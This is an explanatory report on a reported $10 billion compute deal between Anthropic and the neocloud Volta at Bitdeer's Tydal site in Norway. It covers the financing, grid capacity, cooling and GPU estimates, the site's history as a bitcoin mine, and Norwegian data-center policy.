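# Anthropic's $10 billion compute deal with Volta at the Tydal data center in Norway

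## The deal, its parties and the terms needed to follow it

In August 2026 Volta, a cloud company only a few months old, announced a $10 billion agreement to supply computing capacity to an unnamed AI developer. Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and reported a six-year term. At least part of the capacity is to come from Tydal in central Norway, about 25 km from the Swedish border, where the mining company Bitdeer is converting a bitcoin mine into a data center for AI. Volta rents four data halls there from Bitdeer on a 16-year lease and plans to fill them with Nvidia's Vera Rubin computers. Bitdeer aims to hand over the first half of the capacity on December 31, 2026 and the second half three months later.

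Press accounts sometimes confuse two separate contracts. The *compute contract* is between Anthropic and Volta, and is reportedly worth $10 billion over six years. The *lease* is between Volta and Bitdeer, and is worth about $4.7 billion over 16 years. Anthropic has no known contract with Bitdeer.

### The companies

Anthropic, based in San Francisco, needs computing power to train new versions of Claude and to run existing ones for users. Volta is one of its many suppliers. The Decoder's *Anthropic locks in $10 billion of compute from Volta* lists earlier agreements with Google and Broadcom, Amazon, SpaceX and AMD.

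Volta is a *neocloud*, a cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. The large general clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google are called "hyperscalers". Two former executives of the asset manager Brookfield founded Volta in 2026, and its investors include the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Nvidia. The names Volta Infra Holdings and Volta Infrastructure both refer to the whole business. Volta Tydal AS is the Norwegian subsidiary that signed the lease ("AS" marks a Norwegian limited company).

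The landlord, Tydal Data Center AS, is a subsidiary of Bitdeer, a Nasdaq-listed bitcoin-mining company based in Singapore. Bitdeer (2026) described the lease as *colocation*, meaning that the landlord rents out powered and cooled space and the tenant installs its own computers there. Bitdeer's affiliates keep full ownership of the campus.

Nvidia designs the chips. Its Vera Rubin NVL72, the 2026 generation, is a liquid-cooled rack that joins 72 Rubin GPU packages (the processors that do most of the AI computation) with Nvidia's own Vera processors. Nvidia reports that production is ramping up and that racks are running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, among others. Bitdeer calls Dell "the technology provider" for the site without explaining its role, though Dell ordinarily builds and delivers servers around chips such as Nvidia's. Nvidia and Michael Dell's family office both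 own stakes in Volta, so some of the money invested in Volta comes from those who stand to sell it computers.

### One dollar through the chain

Under the compute contract, Anthropic pays Volta for the use of computers that Volta installs and keeps running. Volta has to use that money to pay for the computers, the space they stand in and the electricity they use.

The space is the easiest of these to estimate. Bitdeer put the rent, including services, at an average of about $202 per kilowatt per month over the 16 years, with an increase of 3% each year. On those terms Volta would pay roughly $1.5 billion in its first six years as tenant. That is 15 cents of Anthropic's dollar, provided that the whole $10 billion buys computing at Tydal. (This is a calculation from the published figures; neither company has given such a number. If part of the $10 billion buys computing elsewhere, rent takes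 a larger share of what remains.)

Volta pays for electricity on top of the rent, because Bitdeer passes the bill on. The price is not public. If the halls drew full power around the clock, they would use almost 1.2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Each US cent per kilowatt-hour would then cost Volta roughly $12 million a year, or 0.7 cents of every dollar Anthropic pays. Even at five cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would cost much less than the rent.

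Most of the dollar therefore goes to the computers, the interest on the loans that paid for them, the cost of running the service and any profit Volta makes. Volta has not published the split.

Volta needs money for the computers before Anthropic can use them, and a company this young does not have billions of dollars in hand. *Investing in Volta* (Raghuram and Xu, 2026) describes the usual solution, in which lenders supply most of the money for a data center and look to long customer contracts for repayment. Raghuram and Xu were writing for Andreessen Horowitz, which co-led Volta's latest funding round, so their praise of the company calls for some caution, but this way of financing data centers is ordinary practice in the industry. By late August, JPMorgan had begun to sound out lenders about $5 billion in debt for Volta, according to unnamed people familiar with the financing cited in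 The Next Web's *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta's AI data centre buildout* (2026).

On its second-quarter earnings call, Bitdeer (2026) estimated that it still had about $500 million to spend on the buildings at Tydal and said it planned to cover this with its own loan against the project. Volta's lenders depend on Anthropic paying Volta, while Bitdeer's depend on Volta paying rent. Volta's rent obligation also lasts longer than Anthropic's obligation to Volta, because Volta must pay a fee to leave the lease before year ten, four years after the compute contract reportedly ends.

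### One megawatt through the halls

The industry measures AI data centers in megawatts because power supply limits how many chips a site can run. It counts those megawatts in two ways, and coverage of Tydal mixes the two.

*Gross megawatts* measure all the power the halls draw, including power used for cooling and lost in electrical equipment. *IT megawatts* measure the power available to the computing equipment. Volta's four halls have an estimated 133 gross megawatts and 121 IT megawatts, so about 12 megawatts, or 9%, go to cooling and electrical losses. *Power usage effectiveness* (PUE) is gross power divided by IT power, so a site with no overhead would have a PUE of 1. Here 133 / 121 = 1.10, which matches Bitdeer's figure of "approximately 1.1" for the site.

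The match shows that Bitdeer's numbers are consistent with one another. The real PUE can only be measured once the halls have run under load through a summer and a winter.

Volta's investors describe a 133-megawatt deployment and The Next Web describes a 121-megawatt campus, but both mean the same four halls. The first figure is gross capacity and the second is IT capacity. The whole campus has a gross capacity of 180 megawatts. The other 47 megawatts belong to two more halls that Bitdeer is developing for the second half of 2027, which the lease does not include. Bitdeer quotes its rent per IT kilowatt, and the same rent per gross kilowatt would be about 9% lower.

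None of these figures measures computing power directly. The site's output will depend on how many chips Volta installs and on the design of the network, power supply and cooling around them, according to Wowtale's *Volta Announces $10B AI Infrastructure Deal, Reportedly With Anthropic*.

### The vocabulary of the financing

Lenders to a project like this one care most about whether the income will arrive. Under a *take-or-pay* contract, the customer pays for the capacity it has reserved whether or not it uses it, so the supplier's income does not fall if the customer's business slows down. Whether Anthropic's contract with Volta has such a clause is an important detail that is not public.

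*Project finance* is lending repaid from the contracted income of a single project. The loan is secured by the project's assets, and the lender has little or no claim on the rest of the owner's business. This suits Volta, which has hardly any other business to offer as security.

A *letter of credit* is a bank's promise to pay a creditor if the bank's client does not. Bitdeer expects affiliates of JPMorgan and another large bank to arrange letters of credit totaling about $1.3 billion to back Volta's obligations under the lease. In August, Bitdeer still described them as "anticipated" and subject to conditions.

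A *backstop* is usually a guarantee by a stronger company that a weaker one's payments will be made. Raghuram and Xu, who are investors in Volta, write that it put the Norwegian project together "without a hyperscaler or Nvidia backstop", meaning that no large technology company has guaranteed the project. Bitdeer writes of a "credit backstop" for the same project, but this doesn't contradict them, because Bitdeer means the letters of credit, which come from banks and protect the landlord.

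A *condition precedent* is something that must happen before a signed contract takes effect. In a notice of June 29, Bitdeer (2026) disclosed that it had signed a lease for Tydal that was not yet in force. The outstanding conditions included arrangements between the tenant, which Bitdeer did not name, and the tenant's own customer and suppliers, so the lease could not take effect until the compute contract was in place.

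### What the companies have confirmed

Volta announced the $10 billion figure, the Norwegian site and the existence of a customer. Its press release called the customer only "an AI lab", according to PYMNTS's *Volta Exits Stealth at $2.4 Billion Valuation to Build AI Infrastructure*, which separates the release's contents from Bloomberg's reporting. Bitdeer announced the lease and its terms, and called the customer "a leading AI lab". Bitdeer's Norwegian subsidiary, Tydal Data Center, described the customer as a leading American AI laboratory, according to Digi.no's *Gigantkontrakt for KI-datasenter* (2026).

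Anthropic's name and the six-year term come from Bloomberg, which cited people familiar with the matter. They asked for anonymity because the deal was not public, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic signs USD 10 billion computing deal with Volta Infra*. Many outlets then carried the story, some without a hedge in the headline, but PYMNTS, The Decoder and The Paypers all credit Bloomberg, so the number of articles adds little to the evidence. Wowtale reports that The Times also linked the project to Anthropic. The Norwegian journalist Fossen (2026) wrote only that Anthropic was "probably" the customer, in *Anthropic er trolig kunden i Tydal*.

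Neither Anthropic nor Volta had confirmed that Anthropic was the customer when Wowtale wrote in early August. By August 27, The Next Web was reporting it as fact, but without citing a statement from Anthropic. No confirmation from either company has been found since then, though one may exist. Anthropic is still very likely the customer, because Bloomberg's account is specific and few American AI laboratories could commit to buying $10 billion of computing.

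It is less certain how much of the $10 billion is for Tydal. Raghuram and Xu attribute the whole sum to the 133 megawatts in Norway. The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Deal Underpins Bitdeer's $4.7 Billion Norway AI Lease*, which follows Bloomberg, reports that only part of the service comes from there. Nobody has published Tydal's share, and any price per megawatt calculated by dividing $10 billion by Tydal's capacity assumes that the whole sum is for Tydal.

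Bitdeer values the lease at $4.7 billion for 16 years and $8.0 billion with the eight-year extension, but Nordic press reports disagree on the value in kroner. Digi.no gives 55 billion kroner for the 16 years and nearly 76 billion with the extension. Evertiq's *I norska Tydal bygger Bitdeer AI-datacenter för 45 miljarder* (2026) gives about 45 billion for the 16 years. At the exchange rate implied by Digi.no's figure for the extended lease, $4.7 billion is about 45 billion kroner, which matches Evertiq's figure but not Digi.no's 55 billion. The reason for the higher figure is unclear.

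### Timeline

- **2018:** Bitdeer starts operating in Norway.
- **March 30, 2026:** Bitdeer announces that it has engaged the company DCI to finish developing Tydal as an AI data center.
- **June 29, 2026:** Bitdeer discloses a signed lease for the site that has not yet taken effect.
- **August 4, 2026:** Volta launches publicly and announces the $10 billion agreement. Bitdeer publishes the terms of the lease and names Volta as tenant. Bloomberg names Anthropic as the customer.
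- **August 27, 2026:** The Next Web reports JPMorgan's approach to lenders for $5 billion.
- **October 20, 2026:** Evertiq describes Bitdeer as still building out the site.
- **November 10, 2026:** Bitdeer reports its third-quarter results. The highlights in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bitdeer Q3 2026 earnings* (2026) still list the lease at $4.7 billion and 121 IT megawatts.
- **December 31, 2026:** Bitdeer's target date for the first half of the capacity. The target for the second half is March 31, 2027.

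## Tydal from bitcoin mine to AI data center, up to mid-2026

Tydal is a mountain municipality of about 770 people in the county of Trøndelag, and has had large-scale hydropower since the 1950s. The data center is near the Nea power station, at Kirkvollen, which the municipal council zoned for industry in June 2018. Haakon Bryhni, one of the data center's two founders, explained the choice of location to Viseth (2026) with the line in the interview's title, *Hvis du er et elektron, er Tydal veldig sentralt* ("If you are an electron, Tydal is very central").

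The site is about 200 meters from the Nea substation, which can supply it with power from the regional grid. In an application for a license to extend its power supply, Tydal Data Center (2024) argued that any other solution would mean longer cables, higher costs and more complicated engineering. The site now has an agreement for 180 megawatts. Bryhni compares that to half the electricity use of Trondheim, Norway's third-largest city, according to Evertiq, citing the Swedish broadcaster SVT. The agreed capacity equals more than 230 kilowatts per inhabitant of Tydal.

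### The mining years

Bryhni, a professor of computer networks, and the entrepreneur Lars Naas founded Tydal Data Center AS in April 2021. Its 40-megawatt first phase started running in August 2022, according to the company's application. Evertiq dates the start of operations to 2021, probably confusing it with the company's founding. The local grid company, Tensio, supplied the first phase's power through a temporary installation.

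The tenant was Bitdeer, which filled the site with bitcoin-mining machines, computers that repeat one calculation for a chance to earn newly issued bitcoin. Baxtel's directory entry *BitDeer* describes mobile mining containers next to ordinary mining halls, and immersion cooling, in which the machines sit in tanks of non-conducting liquid. The license application calls the site a "data storage center" and does not mention bitcoin.

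Bitdeer announced in July 2023 that it had begun building a data center at the mine, according to Datacenter Forum's *Crypto company Bitdeer announces Norwegian data center construction* (2023). By January 2024, six new halls with a combined floor area of 10,360 square meters were under construction, along with two high-voltage switchgear buildings and an administration building. This second phase was to add 140 megawatts to the original 40.

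The application budgeted about 247 million kroner, or roughly $25 million, for the whole extension, including the grid connection. The six halls accounted for only 51.5 million kroner of that, about 5,000 kroner per square meter. More than half of the total was for cables, switchgear, transformers and other electrical work. In August 2026, Bitdeer estimated that it still had to spend about $500 million on the buildings, some twenty times the entire 2024 budget for the extension.

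### Bitdeer buys its landlord

On April 3, 2024, Bitdeer agreed to buy Tydal Data Center AS and a sister company, Troll Housing AS, which owned a mining site at Molde on the west coast. MergerLinks (2024) names the sellers as Renol Invest and Bryhni.com, presumably the founders' holding companies. Bitdeer was already the tenant at both sites, so the purchase gave it the land, the buildings and the agreements with the grid company.

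The Energy Mag's *Bitdeer Acquires Its Bitcoin Mining Landlords in Norway for $30M+* (2024) lists the price from Bitdeer's filing as $15 million in cash, a five-year $15 million loan at 6% interest, and 417,130 Bitdeer shares, then worth $3.3 million. These add up to about $33 million. The price also included an option to buy $15 million worth of Bitdeer shares at $35.96 each. At that price the option would also cover 417,130 shares, so it is either a separate item or the same item listed twice. If it is the same item, the fixed part of the price was $30 million.

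The two sites had a combined capacity of 134 megawatts. Since Tydal's first phase was only 40, most of this was at Molde. What Tydal had was room to grow, and Bitdeer was already planning 175 megawatts of new immersion-cooled capacity there by mid-2025. (The license application has 140 megawatts of new capacity and 180 in all. The difference may come from whether the first phase counts as part of the new facility.)

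The price seems very low in hindsight. Bitdeer's later lease to Volta brings in an average of about $290 million a year, so six weeks of rent would cover what Bitdeer paid for both companies. But that rent depends on the hundreds of millions Bitdeer has since had to invest in the buildings, and on a demand for AI capacity that few people in early 2024 would have expected at a bitcoin mine in the Norwegian mountains.

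Bryhni says that Norway's wealth tax forced him to sell. The tax applies to a person's assets every year, whether or not they produce income, and he told Viseth that the value of the data center had pushed his bill to several times his salary as a professor. He said that if he had not sold, he would now own half of what he calls Europe's largest AI data center. He stayed on as chairman, and Bitdeer still names him and Naas as founders in its announcements.

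*Tydal Data Center AS* (2025), a company profile, lists income of 310 million kroner and a profit of 4.7 million for 2024, a margin of 1.5%. These figures show little about how profitable the mine was, because the company belonged to its own tenant from April 2024, and a group can choose which of its companies reports the profit.

### The grid license

On March 28, 2025, the Norwegian energy regulator, NVE, approved the electrical installations for the second phase. NVE's *Anleggskonsesjon* (2025) allows 54 large transformers and eight sets of underground cable, replaces a license from November 2022, and lasts until 2055. The regulator did not hold a public consultation because it expected the installations to have little effect on their surroundings.

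Only 100 of the 180 megawatts are on ordinary terms, according to the letter that came with the license (NVE, 2025). Tensio may disconnect the other 80 under conditions that the company accepted in a voluntary agreement, which matters more for AI than it did for mining. The whole connection could be disconnected until Tensio had finished its own work on the grid.

Volta's four halls will draw up to 133 megawatts, but only 100 megawatts of the campus's supply is on ordinary terms. Tensio can disconnect the other 80 megawatts. If it disconnected all of that, Bitdeer could first shut down the 47 megawatts it is keeping for itself. Volta's halls would still be 33 megawatts short at full load, and would have to use batteries or generators or slow the computers down. This calculation is based on NVE's figures and the later division of the campus, and assumes that the terms of March 2025 still apply.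 How often Tensio expects to disconnect the supply is not public.

### What the council and the neighbors said

The council supported the data center from the start. Tydal Data Center's application describes the council as "very positive", and it had granted building permits for both phases. The mayor, Jens Arne Kvello, told SVT that a rural municipality normally has to offer support to attract a business, but here it was the other way around, Evertiq reports.

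The council's planning papers explain this attitude. *Annonse om kunngjøring og offentlig ettersyn* (2025), a set of public consultation documents from Tydal kommune (the municipality), describes a school built for 160 pupils that has just over 70. The municipality wants more jobs to attract residents, but it had very few homes for them. In December 2024, only two or three houses for sale met modern standards, and the rental market was full.

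The data center had 30 employees in September 2025, according to the company profile. Digi.no reported that it had about 50 by August 2026 and expected 100 jobs at the site. Bryhni's figure includes experts employed by the customers. A hundred jobs would be one for every eight inhabitants. The company was also building 15 houses and had finished nine by August.

The consultation papers concern a plan to pipe some of the data center's waste heat to a new business area of 112,320 square meters on and around the old rock heap. The council began planning in March 2023 with a particular food producer in mind. After the producer pulled out, the council continued planning, now for any business that could use the heat without making much noise. On March 10, 2025, its executive committee voted unanimously to send the plan out for consultation.

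The neighbors objected mostly to the expected effects of the new business area. Two residents worried about light from greenhouses at night and asked for blackout screens. They also wrote that homes in the area already suffered from noise, but did not name the data center as the source. Landowners refused to have pipes dug through their fields, citing bad experience with earlier power cables, and one of them raised the drainage of surface water from the data center. The residents' association of Neabyen, the housing estate next to the planned access road, asked for street lights, a safe route to school and a fence around the playground.

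In response to several of these complaints, the municipality took all cultivated land out of the plan and made the fence a condition for opening a new road. Its chief executive conceded that the environmental drawbacks were considerable, since the area includes old spruce forest with near-threatened species, but judged the benefits to be greater. None of the commenters in the papers opposed the data center itself. However, they were responding to a plan for the land next door, before the conversion to AI, so their comments are a poor measure of what people in Tydal think of the present project.

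According to the council's figures, the planned outlet at the data center could deliver about 60 megawatts of heat, but the conduits already laid under the county road have room for only 30, a sixth of the campus's full power. Any district-heating system above 10 megawatts needs its own license from NVE.

By November 2026 the company had built a road to a nearby municipal plot and laid heating pipes, fiber and electrical conduits to it, Viseth reports. Bryhni suggested growing tomatoes, cucumbers and perhaps mangoes there, or farming Arctic char and feeding the plants with the fish waste. He expects greenhouses to need a new source of heat because burning propane, the usual method, will be illegal from 2031. He did not name a business that had agreed to buy the heat.

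### The contract with DCI

On March 30, 2026, Bitdeer (2026) announced that Data Center Installations AS (DCI) would design and carry out the conversion to AI. DCI, a Norwegian contractor that builds only data centers and other critical infrastructure, has belonged to the Swedish installation group Sparc since 2025. Bitdeer said it chose DCI because the contractor had worked with several of Norway's leading data center operators. The announcement does not include a price.

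The contract covers the entire campus, 180 gross megawatts. Bitdeer wanted the campus built mainly for colocation of Vera Rubin systems and according to Nvidia's reference design, a standard plan for a hall's power, cooling and layout. Following this design made the halls suitable for any customer who wanted to install Nvidia's newest racks. Bitdeer did not name a tenant at this stage. It disclosed a signed lease on June 29 but did not name Volta as the tenant until August 4.

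In March 2026, Bitdeer expected completion that December. The August schedule was slower, with only half of Volta's 133 megawatts due by December, about 37% of the capacity promised for that month in the March announcement.

Tydal is one of several Bitdeer sites that have changed purpose. In a release about its AI cloud, Bitdeer listed it with projects in Washington State, Tennessee and Ohio, two of them former bitcoin mines. Bryhni told the regional newspaper Adresseavisen that the mining machines at Tydal were gone by the summer of 2026, Digi.no reports.

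### Why a mining hall cannot simply take AI racks

Bitcoin mines and AI data centers both use very large amounts of electricity, so a grid connection is equally useful to either, but converting a mine into an AI data center means changing most of the infrastructure between the substation and the chips.

AI racks concentrate much more power in a small area than mining machines do. A Vera Rubin rack draws around 200 kilowatts on less than one square meter of floor. A typical mining machine draws three or four kilowatts, and the operator can spread thousands of them along shelves. Mining is still dense when measured over a whole building. The extension planned in 2024 would have used 140 megawatts in 10,360 square meters, or 13.5 kilowatts per square meter.

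The wiring also has to change. The 2024 plan had 210 outlets along heavy metal power rails, each rated at 1,200 amperes and 415 volts. In a three-phase system that is √3 × 415 × 1,200, or about 860 kilowatts per outlet, enough for some 240 mining machines or four AI racks. The outlets can provide enough power, but the equipment after them must deliver it to a few points, each with protection and a second supply route.

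**Cooling.** Fans can cool an ordinary mining machine, and immersion tanks can cool a denser one. The Vera Rubin rack uses neither method. Liquid runs through metal plates that sit on the chips, and a heat exchanger passes the heat on to the building's own water circuit. The required flow follows from a simple formula:

flow = heat ÷ (heat capacity of water × rise in temperature)

For a rack of 210 kilowatts and water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius, the required flow is 210 ÷ (4.2 × 10), or 5 liters per second. Cooling all 121 IT megawatts would require circulating nearly 3 cubic meters of water per second. A mining hall has no pipes, pumps or heat exchangers for this. The cooling must also keep running through a power failure, since chips packed this densely overheat quickly once the flow stops.

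**Interruptions.** Each guess a mining machine makes is independent of the others, so if the power fails, the owner loses only the income for that period. This is why miners readily accept cheap electricity that the grid company may cut off. Training an AI model ties thousands of GPUs together in one calculation. They exchange results many times a minute, and when some stop, the rest have to wait. The operator then restarts the job from the last saved copy and loses all work done since. If the computers are answering users' questions instead, an outage slows or stops the service.

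A bitcoin mine can do without backup power because a miner loses little from an interruption. An AI hall needs batteries that take over within a fraction of a second, and either generators or much larger batteries for longer outages. A mine also draws a steady load, while the power use of a hall training AI models can jump by many megawatts within seconds, because thousands of GPUs calculate at the same moment and then pause together to exchange data.

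A mining machine sends and receives so little data that an ordinary internet connection can serve a whole hall. AI racks need a dense network of optical cables between them, because the slowest link can delay the entire calculation. The site also needs several high-capacity fiber routes to the outside world, which should follow different paths so that one digging accident cannot cut them all.

Nvidia's recent liquid-cooled racks weigh around one and a half tonnes each, excluding the pipes and power rails above them. The raised floors common in older computer rooms may not hold that weight. Floor strength is probably the smallest obstacle to converting a bitcoin mine, since immersion tanks full of liquid are also heavy, but an engineer still has to check each hall.

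The conversion therefore keeps the land, the permits, the grid connection and at least some of the buildings. Bitdeer is developing four halls for Volta and two for itself. The 2024 application also had six halls, so they are probably the same buildings.

### How the new design deals with this

The reported design for the converted halls includes "4N/3" redundancy, four battery systems, two water supplies and a closed cooling loop. These details are less certain than the grid figures because they don't appear in Bitdeer's March announcement or the license documents.

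In this notation, N is the equipment needed to carry the full load. The safest common arrangement, 2N, has two of everything and leaves half of it idle. With 4N/3 there are four units, each able to carry a third of the load. All four normally run at 75% of capacity. If one fails, the other three go up to 100% and the computers keep running without interruption. The owner buys 133% of the necessary equipment instead of 200%. However, a second failure during a repair leaves only two thirds of the required power. The wiring must also be able to move each rack's load to the units that still work.

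Four battery systems would fit this pattern if each could deliver 60 megawatts, since any three could then carry a load of 180. The cables to the substation happen to have the same ratio of capacity to load. According to Tydal Data Center's application, there are eight sets of 30 megawatts each, or 240 in total, so any six can carry the full 180. But the sets run through only two conduits, and damage to all the cables in one conduit would leave 120 megawatts.

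The best available source for the size of the batteries is Bryhni, who told Viseth that the site would have the largest battery in the Nordic countries, able to carry all 180 megawatts. That figure is for power, but how long the battery would last in an outage depends on the energy it holds, in megawatt-hours. At full load, 180 megawatt-hours would last an hour and 15 would last five minutes. Without the energy figure, it is impossible to tell whether the battery is meant to run the site until generators start or to replace them. If only the 80 interruptible megawatts were disconnected, the same battery would last more than twice as long.

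Bryhni also wants to use the batteries to relieve the grid, which is one of his research interests. He calls Tydal a "breathing data center", meaning that it can switch to its batteries when the grid is under strain and leave more power for others. He told Viseth that it would take several hundred thousand Teslas to free up as much power. A separate bank of high-voltage capacitors handles the rapid swings in the GPUs' demand by storing and releasing small amounts of energy very quickly.

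The closed cooling loop recirculates the same water, so the site needs little new water once the loop is full. A second water supply lets the operator refill or top up the loop if the first fails. Bryhni told Digi.no that the company had leased dark fiber in many directions. Dark fiber is unused cable already in the ground, to which the tenant connects its own equipment. Several Norwegian fiber companies also have connections at the site, which the customer will need if it is to serve users across Europe from there.

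### How many GPUs fit into 121 megawatts

Volta has not announced how many racks it will install, but the power supply limits the number. Estimating the maximum requires knowing how much power each rack draws and what share of the 121 IT megawatts goes to network switches, storage, ordinary servers and a safety margin.

The first input is less well supported than the second. Trade estimates before the launch of the Vera Rubin NVL72 put it at roughly 190 kilowatts in a power-saving configuration and 230 in the fastest one. The calculation below uses these figures as assumptions because neither Volta nor Bitdeer has said how the racks at Tydal will run. It uses 10 to 20% for the second input.

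| Case | Power per rack | Share for other equipment | Racks | GPU packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most racks | 190 kW | 10% | 573 | about 41,300 |
| Middle | 210 kW | 15% | 489 | about 35,200 |
| Fewest racks | 230 kW | 20% | 420 | about 30,200 |

In the middle case, 85% of the 121 megawatts, or 102.9 megawatts, goes to the racks. At 0.21 megawatts per rack, that is enough for 489 full racks, each with 72 GPU packages. Each package contains two large chips, so counting chips instead of packages doubles the total.

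Bitdeer's site in Malaysia provides a check on the range in the table. It reportedly has 21.7 IT megawatts for 128 racks of the GB300, Nvidia's previous generation, or 170 kilowatts per rack with everything included. Tydal would hold fewer than the roughly 710 racks that rate implies, because a Vera Rubin rack needs more power than a GB300 rack. If the GB300 rack itself draws about 140 kilowatts, the other 30, around 18% of the total, are for networking, storage and margin. Applying that share to Tydal gives between 430 and 530 Vera Rubin racks, or 31,000 to 38,000 GPU packages, well inside the table's range.

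Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026) projects that a data center under construction in northern Norway will have 92 IT megawatts at the end of 2026 and computing power equal to 265,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. At the same ratio of computing power to IT megawatts, Tydal would have the equivalent of about 350,000 H100s. The two sites may use different mixes of chips, so this second comparison is rougher than the first and shows only the order of magnitude.

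In August 2026, a few days after the lease became public, the company behind the data center gave a million GPU hours to the university NTNU and the research institute Simula. Fossen (2026), in *Tydal gir en million GPU-timer til NTNU og Simula*, put the value at 100 million kroner. Bryhni, who studied at NTNU and works at Simula's Oslo center, plans to give away another million hours. The estimated 35,000 GPUs in Volta's halls would get through a million hours in a little over a day. Olivia, the machine Norwegian researchers now rely on, has 448 GPUs and would need three months.

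## Other Nordic bitcoin-mining sites and Norwegian policy on them

Tydal is one of several Nordic sites where bitcoin miners obtained large grid connections before AI companies wanted them. Some of these sites now run AI chips, while others still mine bitcoin. Norwegian politicians are arguing over which data centers should get the country's power.

### Why miners went north, and why AI companies followed

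A bitcoin miner earns the same for a calculation in any country, so the price of electricity largely decides where mining is profitable. Northern Norway and northern Sweden have many hydropower stations, few people and too few power lines to send all the surplus south, which keeps local prices low. In 2024, wholesale electricity averaged roughly €25 per megawatt-hour in the northernmost price areas of both countries, about €30 in central Norway, which includes Tydal, and about €50 in southwestern Norway. At €30, running Volta's four halls at full load for a year would cost about €35 million before grid charges and tax. Iceland has no power cable to the rest of Europe, so its hydropower and geothermal producers can sell only to buyers on the island.

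Data centers in Norway also need less energy for cooling than those in warmer countries, according to the Norwegian Government's *A data centre industry for a greener future*. In Digitalisation World's *Becoming the world’s most sustainable data centre nation*, Linda Hofstad Helleland, the minister responsible under an earlier government, sought to attract investors by advertising surplus renewable energy, low prices and a cool climate.

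AI companies can pay far more than miners for the same grid connection. Bitdeer's rent at Tydal is almost 28 US cents for every kilowatt-hour the computers could use, excluding the cost of electricity. Since 2024, a bitcoin mine has typically earned roughly ten cents per kilowatt-hour, which has to cover both its machines and its power.

They are also in a hurry, and new connections are slow. Norway has no standard waiting time. Where the grid has room, a customer may need only a cable and a transformer, but a new high-voltage line commonly takes around ten years from the first plans to operation. Tveitdal (2026), in *Regjeringen vil satse på «samfunnsnyttige» datasentre*, gives figures from Statnett, the state-owned company that runs the national transmission grid:

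| Data center capacity in Norway, November 2026 | Megawatts |
|---|---|
| Connected | 800 |
| Reserved but not yet connected | 4,200 |
| In the queue | 9,100 |
| Informal inquiries | 18,000 |
| For comparison: Norway's highest total demand | just over 25,000 |

Many of these projects will never be built, but even excluding informal inquiries, they add up to more than half of the country's peak demand.

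The northern grid no longer has much spare capacity either. Statnett has paused new capacity reservations north of the Svartisen glacier, an area that includes Narvik. In a June letter to the energy regulator, Statnett (2026) attributed the pause to the overall risk to the area's power supply and argued that new power stations there would be especially important for connecting more customers. A bitcoin mine that already has a grid connection does not need to wait for a new reservation.

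### What became of other mines

Glomfjord, an old industrial town just north of the Arctic Circle, is the closest Norwegian parallel to Tydal. The Australian company Arkon Energy bought a 30-megawatt data center there in 2022 and used it to mine bitcoin. In 2024 it spun off Nscale, a neocloud that took over the site for AI. Nscale planned to double the capacity to 60 megawatts and was still expanding there in August 2026, according to Digi.no's *Bloomberg* (2026). No single large customer at the site is known.

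Nscale's site near Narvik is much larger and has never been used to mine bitcoin. Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker announced it with OpenAI in July 2025 as Stargate Norway, and Microsoft later became the main customer. The site has a reservation for 230 megawatts and was still under construction in October 2026 (Sævold, 2026, *Disse nært forestående datasentrene rammes av Statnett-frysen*).

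The Canadian company HIVE has had a mining site in Boden, northern Sweden, since 2018, with a capacity of about 30 megawatts. It originally used graphics processors to mine ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. When Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, HIVE began renting some of its processors to AI customers, but it also installed bitcoin machines. In July 2023 Sweden abolished a tax discount for all data centers, which raised the tax on their electricity from 0.6 öre to about 36 öre per kilowatt-hour, an increase larger than the wholesale price of power in Boden.

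In Iceland, the data center company atNorth's campus in Reykjanesbær hosted many bitcoin miners in its early years and has since moved toward scientific computing and AI. The American AI cloud company Crusoe, a former bitcoin miner, became a tenant in 2023 and agreed in 2025 to expand to about 57 megawatts. Iceland's state power company, Landsvirkjun, stopped accepting new mining customers in December 2021, when its reservoirs were low.

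Bitdeer's other Norwegian site, at Molde, seems to have remained a bitcoin mine. Data Center Map's *Tydal Data Center* lists it among the company's mining locations, and Bitdeer omitted it from its 2026 list of AI projects. Molde was the larger of the two mines in 2024, though Tydal had more room to grow, so the size of the existing mine evidently did not decide which site Bitdeer converted.

None of these former bitcoin mines has made a change as large as Tydal's, from mining to 121 megawatts of IT capacity for a single tenant in about a year.

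### Norwegian policy, 2016 to 2026

Norway at first encouraged data centers of every kind. From 2016 it gave large ones a discount on the electricity tax, and some miners benefited. The government withdrew the discount from cryptocurrency mining at the start of 2023. Miners then paid the ordinary rate, about 16 øre per kilowatt-hour for most of that year, while other data centers paid about half an øre.

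The Norwegian digitalization ministry's *Forskrift om datasenter* (2024) requires every data center operator above 0.5 megawatts to register with the communications authority before starting up, so that the government knows where the data centers are. The rule took effect on January 1, 2025, and existing sites had until July 1 to register. Datacenter Forum (2025) explains that an operator can begin work as soon as it has sent in the form, because registration is not a permit. By July 2026 the register had 113 data centers, according to Digi.no's *Høyre og SV etterlyser konsesjonskrav for datasentre* (2026).

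Some members of Stortinget, the Norwegian parliament, wanted to end mining altogether, and in its 2024–25 session Stortinget considered a proposal for the government to start winding down all existing mines by September 2025. On June 20, 2025, the government instead announced a plan to temporarily ban new data centers that mine with the most power-intensive technology, possibly from that autumn. The digitalization minister, Karianne Tung, argued that mining used a lot of power and created few jobs and little local income (Rasmussen, 2025, *Norway plans temporary ban on power intensive cryptocurrency mining*).

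The ban on new mining sites was apparently not yet in place on March 12, 2026, because parliament voted that day to ask the government to formally propose one. *Norway and Data centres*, a commentary by the law firm BAHR, notes that it is still unsettled how much mining a data center must do to count as a mining site if it also does other work.

On the same day, parliament rejected a national licensing system for all data centers. The Socialist Left Party's proposal, printed in Stortinget's *Innst. 140 S (2025–2026)*, would have required data centers to be socially useful, be open about their owners and customers, and use their waste heat. The governing Labour Party, the Progress Party and the Liberals voted against it. Tung mainly argued that the real shortage was of power and grid capacity, and that another permit would slow projects down without shortening the queue. According to Schjødt's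 *New resolutions on data centres from the Norwegian Parliament*, municipalities still decided whether data centers could be built, while NVE licensed the electrical installations and the grid companies judged whether there was enough capacity.

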